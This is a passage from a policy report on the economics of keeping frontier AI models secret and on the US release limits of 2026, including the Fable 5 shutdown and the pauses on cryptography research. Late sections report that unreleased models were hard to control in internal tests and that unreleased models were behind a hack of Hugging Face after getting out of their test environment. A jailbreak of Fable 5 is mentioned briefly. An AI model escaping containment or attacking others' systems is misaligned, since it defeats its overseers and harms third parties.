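| US civilian and military intelligence, fiscal 2024 | $106 billion a year |

Secret research at one company would cost more each year than the whole Manhattan Project did, adjusted for inflation. However, the American economy is far larger than it was in the 1940s. The bomb project took about 0.4% of national output in its peak year, and the same share today would be well over $100 billion. The United States could afford $44 billion a year, which is less than 1% of federal spending. Replacing the revenue of both OpenAI and Anthropic would cost about as much as the country spends on all its intelligence work.

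The bill would probably grow beyond $44 billion. Anthropic's computing expenses nearly quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. If research costs grew that fast for another year, they would rise from $35 billion to about $130 billion. Better algorithms might slow the increase, but Kaplan still called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Congress would have to decide each year whether to keep up with rivals whose customers were paying for their growth.

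The budget also leaves out the cost of data centers the company would no longer need. By November, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion over as long as twenty years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Tully found that the company could not cancel 70% of the $630 billion committed in seven of the largest contracts. A secret project could use some of the capacity for research. Other AI companies might rent the rest, since computing was scarce in 2026, but if they didn't, the government would probably have to help.

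### Investors pay for sales that have not happened yet

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received $110.8 billion from investors and only $3.9 billion in cash from its operations. In November it raised a record $81.3 billion in its stock offering (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The offering valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Combs, *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*, 2026), about 22 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. The shares opened 34% higher (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

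Investors would be unlikely to pay such a price for a company they expected to lose its customers. If the government announced it would classify the next generation of models, Anthropic's value could fall sharply while its current revenue stayed the same. The company would then find it harder to raise money, and it would have to pay its staff more in cash because their shares would be worth less.

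Ordinary shareholders would have little power to stop managers from accepting such an arrangement. According to Anthropic's *S-1/A-3*, an amended prospectus, a company controlled by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must weigh its public mission alongside shareholders' profits. Shareholders could still sell their shares, and new investors could refuse to buy.

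### Data centers and cloud companies

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing from cloud companies, which build data centers because they expect many customers to use them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts worldwide capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year. A secret project would benefit from that spending even if it never sold anything, because the same demand pays for new chip designs and factories. Taking one company's models off the market would not end the demand, but a ban on selling any frontier model might reduce it considerably.

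The same cloud companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, have also invested in Anthropic, use its models and compete with it, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. They sell Claude through their platforms too, and Epoch AI estimates that these sales brought in roughly $1 billion in 2025. If Claude became secret, they would lose some sales and part of the value of their investments, and have empty capacity to fill.

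Anthropic has begun leasing data centers for its exclusive use. These might be easier to secure than ordinary cloud facilities, but its partners will still manage the buildings.

### What users contribute besides money

Users also find mistakes that a company's own testers miss. For example, Anthropic's filter for nuclear weapons questions raised false alarms only on real traffic. A few thousand officials would find problems that came up in their own work, but they would send far fewer kinds of requests than the public.

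A company can also learn from its sales when a model has disappointed people. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter of 2026, down from 144% in the second. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) attributes part of the slowdown to customers' dislike of several Claude models and to a strong rival from OpenAI. He also mentions claims that the slowdown was partly seasonal, so sales are a noisy signal. Still, a government laboratory that was the only permitted supplier would not learn from customers leaving for a competitor.

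A secret project could replace some of this with paid testers and study complaints about similar public models. That would work better for ordinary tasks than for abilities that only the secret model had.

### Could older models pay for newer ones?

The government would need to pay much less if a company could sell older models while keeping newer ones secret (lagged release). Anthropic's figures for early 2026 make this look possible, because the company spent only about 15 cents of each dollar of sales on serving its models, and most of the rest could go toward research.

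At the third-quarter rate, the company had revenue of about $68 billion a year and spent $62 billion, excluding the donation charges. It could have lost about 10% of its sales before spending exceeded revenue, or about 40% if it had cut every expense except research and serving customers. It would still have needed managers and some sales staff, so the actual limit was between 10% and 40%.

Customers could leave quickly if a competitor offered something better. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many of its contracts let customers reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. As of June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, or only about two months of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Price competition had also begun. New prices and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between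 the second and third quarters, according to Nolan.

The effect on sales would therefore depend on whether other companies had to wait too. If only Anthropic held back its newest model, customers could switch to OpenAI or Google the same day. If every American company waited, they would mostly compete with each other's older models and with Chinese open-weight models some months behind the best American ones. A delay of two or three months might then lose them few sales. After a year's delay, American companies would be selling worse models than customers could download.

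Based on these figures, this arrangement looks much cheaper than ending public sales, as long as the delay is short and applies to all the main American competitors. The government might have to pay only for extra security and some lost revenue, instead of $35 billion or more a year. An individual company would have little reason to volunteer for it.

### When a model is worth more inside the company

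Thiergart and colleagues, who drafted the SL5 Standard, expect the most valuable use of frontier models to shift from serving customers to doing research inside AI companies. A model that helps build a better successor could be worth more to a company than the subscriptions it would bring in. The company might then keep its best model on a closed network, even without a government order.

Anthropic's prospectus gives this idea some support. Mowshowitz reads the core of the company's business plan as getting AI to improve AI, and says the company claims it will lose to rivals if it fails to do so. According to Rijo, the November amendment added that future models might soon meet the company's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

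Anthropic's spending on computing is weak evidence of the same shift. Research took about 60% of it in 2025, by Epoch's estimate, and perhaps 73% in the first half of 2026. But the two estimates use different methods, and the second probably counts some computing for free users as research. Research spending also includes training the models that customers will later buy, so it doesn't measure how much a company gains from using its own models.

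If AI made research much cheaper, a company could fund secret work with a smaller public business, or a government could fund it more easily. But cheaper research would help rivals too, and the leading companies might do more research instead of spending less.

For now, a company that used its best model only for research would still need revenue from something else. Anthropic owes its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars whether or not customers stay, and its prospectus says it must "expand revenue rapidly" to pay them. Faster research could help increase revenue, but only if the company eventually sold the resulting models or something made with them.

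## Governments and companies limit who may use new models, 2026

AI companies have to sell their models to pay for the next ones, but in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI held back several of their best. They did so partly by choice and partly because the US government asked or ordered them to.

### Mythos Preview goes to a few partners

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model with a breakthrough ability to hack into computer systems. It did not put the model on general sale. RUSI explained that Anthropic let selected companies and security researchers use Mythos through a program called Project Glasswing to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

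Each flaw the partners repaired made a later public release a little less dangerous, because attackers cannot use a flaw once it is fixed. The benefit depends on users installing the repairs, which can take hospitals and factories months or years. It is also smaller for software whose makers were not partners.

No law required Anthropic to do any of this. It chose the partners, set the terms and protected the weights as an ordinary trade secret. On June 2 it announced that it was giving more organizations access, partly to make amends with Europeans.

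### A classified test and a 30-day review

On the same day, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed agencies including the NSA to design a classified test of how well a model can attack computers. A model that did well enough would become a "covered frontier model." Officials would then ask its developer for up to 30 days to examine it before the company gave it to "other trusted partners," such as operators of critical infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service. The public would get the model after those partners.

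The government classified the test and the passing mark, but not the models. A company could sell a covered model to anyone after the review, and in theory it could refuse the review, because the order does not authorize mandatory licensing.

Officials have good reasons to hide the test questions. A company that knew them could train its model to do badly on them, and foreign hackers could learn which attacks worry the United States most. Hiding the threshold is harder to justify. RUSI points out that the European Union's AI Office can also demand access to models, but that its powers are set out in a published law. The policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, noted that American export rules published key lengths for encryption while officials kept their assessment methods classified. Companies therefore knew which products the rules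 covered.

A public threshold for AI would be harder to choose. Lawmakers have usually proposed 10^26 training operations. Anthropic used less than that for most of the models it released in 2026, so a rule based only on that threshold would have missed them. De Mooy would use such a threshold only for initial screening and have the government publish the kinds of ability that bring a model under review.

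The Congressional Research Service also warned that if agencies collect sensitive details about every leading model, spies will have a new reason to break into federal systems.

### Anthropic switches off Fable 5

On June 9 Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos but with safeguards meant to make it fit for general use. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter ordering the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside" the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic cut off access to both models for all customers that day, including Americans, because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed on sale.

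Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration in which someone used the technique to find a few minor, known software flaws. It said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

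If that account is complete, the order did little for security, because customers could get the same thing elsewhere. Officials applying the 2020 rule for satellite imagery would have checked for that. But the account comes from the company that lost its product, and officials may have had evidence they did not share. Anthropic also conceded that probably no model could resist every jailbreak. It claimed only that thousands of hours of testing, some of it by the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, had not found a jailbreak that worked across a broad range of hacking tasks.

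At a G7 meeting in France the following week, Trump said that Anthropic was no longer a threat to national security. The company and the White House began working on a way to judge how serious a model's flaw is. De Mooy counts nineteen days of shutdown, so access would have returned around July 1. She gives no reason for the reversal, so it is unclear whether Anthropic changed its safeguards, the government changed its mind, or both.

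The shutdown also gives a rough idea of how much a short interruption hinders copying. Customers could not use Fable 5 for 19 of the 37 days between its launch and the announcement of Moonshot's Kimi K3, yet the American security agencies say the model still contributed to K3.

### Why a rule about nationality shut out everyone

An API receives text and a code that identifies the account. The company may also know a billing address and can usually tell roughly where a request came from. None of this reveals the citizenship of the person typing. An American bank with one account may have thousands of foreign employees. Another customer may have built an app that passes along questions from its own users, whom Anthropic never deals with.

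As an invented example, suppose a model has 10 million users, 3 million of them foreign nationals and the rest Americans, and the company checks everyone's passport. If the check is wrong about one person in a thousand in each group, 3,000 foreign nationals keep access, any one of whom could put the company in breach of the order, and 7,000 Americans lose a product they are entitled to use. A company would need weeks or months to set up even this imperfect check, but the June order took effect immediately.

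Foreign engineers help build and run these models, so Anthropic also had to lock some staff out of systems they were responsible for.

Earlier export limits were easier to obey because they applied to things a seller could see. General Electric knew which factory in France was receiving its engine cores. A satellite company under a shutter order would know which places to leave out of its pictures. The seller of a mass-market chatbot would have to find out something about each user that is unrelated to the service.

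Nationality was also a poor predictor of who might misuse the model. An American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one, and most of the foreigners who lost access were ordinary customers.

For nineteen days, an export control kept the American public from using a model, even though the control still allowed Americans to use it. Within the company, the control was less strict than classification would have been, because American employees could still handle the weights without security clearances. No published account indicates that the government classified the weights of these models or of any other commercial model. Classification is also unlikely because Fable 5 returned to public sale from commercial data centers, where workers without clearances can reach the machines.

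### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to everyone on June 26. Instead it began with a few partners and told the government who they were, which it said the government had requested. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the change on X as "bad news." On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes these announcements as evidence that companies now needed permission to release a model.

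A two-week delay is more useful for some purposes than others. It extends the lead over rivals who copy the model's answers by at most two weeks, which is very little if they are four to seven months behind. Two weeks may be long enough for testers to find an obvious failure in the safeguards, or for a large software company to fix an urgent flaw, but it is far too short for most organizations to update old equipment.

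In early August the White House reportedly finished the framework the June order had called for but declined to publish it. By then about 100 organizations had approval for early access to new models, De Mooy wrote, but nobody had published the criteria for choosing the organizations. The administration had also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing office, to stop publishing reports on the models it assessed.

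More of the process had therefore become secret, beyond the test itself, while the models went on sale. In June the public could read the order that set up the review, although the test and threshold were classified. The public did not learn why the government shut off Fable 5 or the conditions for releasing GPT-5.6, and by August the rules were secret too.

*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that members of Congress attacked the strategy as "ad-hoc." De Mooy thought a review before release was reasonable in principle, but wanted the government to set a firm time limit. If the review was unfinished when the time ran out, the company would be free to release the model unless officials named a law that allowed them to stop it. As things stood, nobody outside the process knew when the 30 days began or what happened when they ended.

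In late September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on the safety of very powerful AI. They promised internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

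The accord dealt with how companies supervise themselves and left the August framework unpublished. In mid-October, Adam Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such sharing matters for safety as well as diplomacy, since British testers had helped examine Fable 5 before its launch.

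### The case for the limits, and the objections

The security argument for limiting access is that these models can help hackers. Anthropic reported that in late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group had used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. A better model could help more attackers do the same thing faster. Once it is on general sale, the company can block accounts but cannot undo the damage users have already caused. Testing the model first and giving defenders access before the public impose little burden if they delay general release by only a few weeks.

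RUSI accepts much of this, but warns that officials may be paying too much attention to the newest closed models. Hackers also depend on skill and on the software they build around a model, and open-weight models were catching up on hacking tests. Many victims still lack basic protections against fake emails and stolen passwords, and limiting a model's release does not fix that.

Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, is more worried about who controls the limits. After the government had switched off one company's product, other companies could hardly treat its requests as optional. He imagines a president secretly approving one political party, but not the other, as a trusted partner before an election. A president could also hold back one company's model while a favored competitor released its own.

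There is no evidence that the administration did either of these things. Conner accepts that the administration's action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily. But the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court at the time, so the company had reason to wonder whether officials were treating it fairly. The government published neither its evidence nor its criteria, so outsiders could not check whether they were. Conner wants Congress to require disclosure, guarantee companies access to the courts, and perhaps give itself the power to overrule the president.

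The June order also showed foreign customers that they could lose an American model overnight. RUSI expected this to encourage other countries to build their own models or rely on open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. British companies had just announced plans for what they called a fully sovereign frontier model. If many foreign customers switched permanently to Chinese models, the United States would gain little from having kept them off American ones for a few weeks.

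### Models that stay inside the company

By November, some people inside the companies were asking whether the public should get the best models at all. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. Some people wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, while others wanted to stop training new ones.

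OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." An earlier hack of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, supports that reply, because unreleased models were responsible for it. A badly controlled model that is kept secret from customers and rivals can still get out of its test environment and attack someone else's computers.

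At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would pause the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Anthropic had also put off training its next model by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reported the same day in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Models already on sale, such as Fable 5.2, remained on sale.

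This is a self-imposed form of lagged release with no fixed end, since the filters could take weeks or much longer to improve. Anthropic still had to pay for its computing contracts and had no assurance that competitors would wait. Amodei wants laws that would control the pace of the whole industry, which would reduce the penalty for holding back first. He rejects a complete halt, partly because he fears that authoritarian governments would then build powerful AI first.

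Some of the people Mills interviewed suggested a compromise in which companies would keep their best models internal and provide outsiders with products for business, science and mathematics. A drug company might pay for a list of promising molecules without being able to use the model that produced it. Rivals would find the model harder to copy because they could not choose the questions or collect millions of answers. But a chatbot's customers pay largely for the freedom to ask anything, and it is not clear that finished results would earn as much.

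Internal models are also easier to guard than public ones, but a secret model far ahead of the public ones is more valuable to steal.

### Secret weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

On December 2, three US cybersecurity agencies announced that AI companies had told them about discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to newer encryption designed to resist future quantum computers.

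Three days later, a joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI added that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics. They do not affect the newer US standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were withholding even the exact dates of discovery. They were also strengthening the safeguards on their public and internal models so that the models would not help anyone develop similar attacks.

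The companies and the government were trying to hide the weakness while telling everyone to prepare for it. Those aims conflict, because a useful warning has to indicate what people should replace. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used library of encryption code, guessed from the algorithms the NSA had flagged that the secret was an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, which are commonly used to protect websites. Bruce Schneier reported hearing something similar from a source. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, a survey of the affair by the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026), includes both accounts. Neither the companies nor the government has confirmed them, but even a correct hint that a weakness exists would save a rival much searching. Outsiders had no such hint when GCHQ kept public-key cryptography secret in the 1970s.

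The government was considering much stronger controls. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic had reportedly stopped in October and Google in November. The NSA had also sent the companies proposed rules that would require researchers to have security clearances for sensitive work and give the agency a "first look" at significant results. Reuters' two anonymous sources did not establish whether the rules would be compulsory or who would enforce them.

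Soghoian says the NSA shut the research down, whereas Reuters' sources say it requested the pause. If the pause was only a request, a company can end it. It is also unclear how the NSA could classify the results of the companies' own research without their cooperation.

Altman thinks the government is right to decide who sees such work because it has a strong interest in encryption. Soghoian thinks the attempt will fail because foreign AI companies can do the same research, and "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." The joint statement also cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries.

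One source told Reuters that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months. Some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, in which case the pause had used up about two-thirds of the American lead in this field. The share falls to less than a third using Epoch AI's average of seven months. Both fractions are probably too high, since American companies kept improving their models in general and could resume the work with better ones. The delay helps only if officials and companies use it to replace the weak algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing their own in the first half of 2027, and much of the internet will take longer.

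### Who decides, who may look and who can appeal

The limits of 2026 fell somewhere between ordinary company secrecy and classification.

| | Company secrecy | Government release limits of 2026 | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The company's managers | Officials, through requests or an export order | An official with authority to classify |
| Who may look | Anyone the company chooses, including foreigners | Government testers, then approved partners; in June, no foreign nationals | Cleared people who need the information |
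| Reasons | None required | None published | The official must be able to describe the damage to national security |
| End date | Whenever the company likes | Up to 30 days for the review, with no published rule on extensions | A set date or event, normally within ten years |
| Appeal | Only to the company | No published procedure | People with access may challenge the decision, and outsiders may request a review |

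Classification formally gives people more ways to object than the release limits did, but a challenge to a classification decision can take years. The release limits did much less harm to customers because they lasted only two or three weeks.

Company secrecy is the easiest kind to reverse, but outsiders have the least right to question it. A hospital that Anthropic leaves out of an early release can only ask again or try another supplier. To address this, Amodei proposes bringing outside evaluators into the company and giving them roughly the access an employee has. Anthropic has begun doing this, and the evaluators can see problems that no customer would. But they are there by the company's invitation, so Amodei also wants the law to require such access.

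For researchers, the main difference between confidentiality and classification is whether they keep access to their own work. A foreign cryptographer at an AI company can now help find a weakness, keep it confidential and continue studying it. According to one of Reuters' sources, some non-American cryptographers fear that the government will classify their discoveries, which would bar them from reading what they had written.
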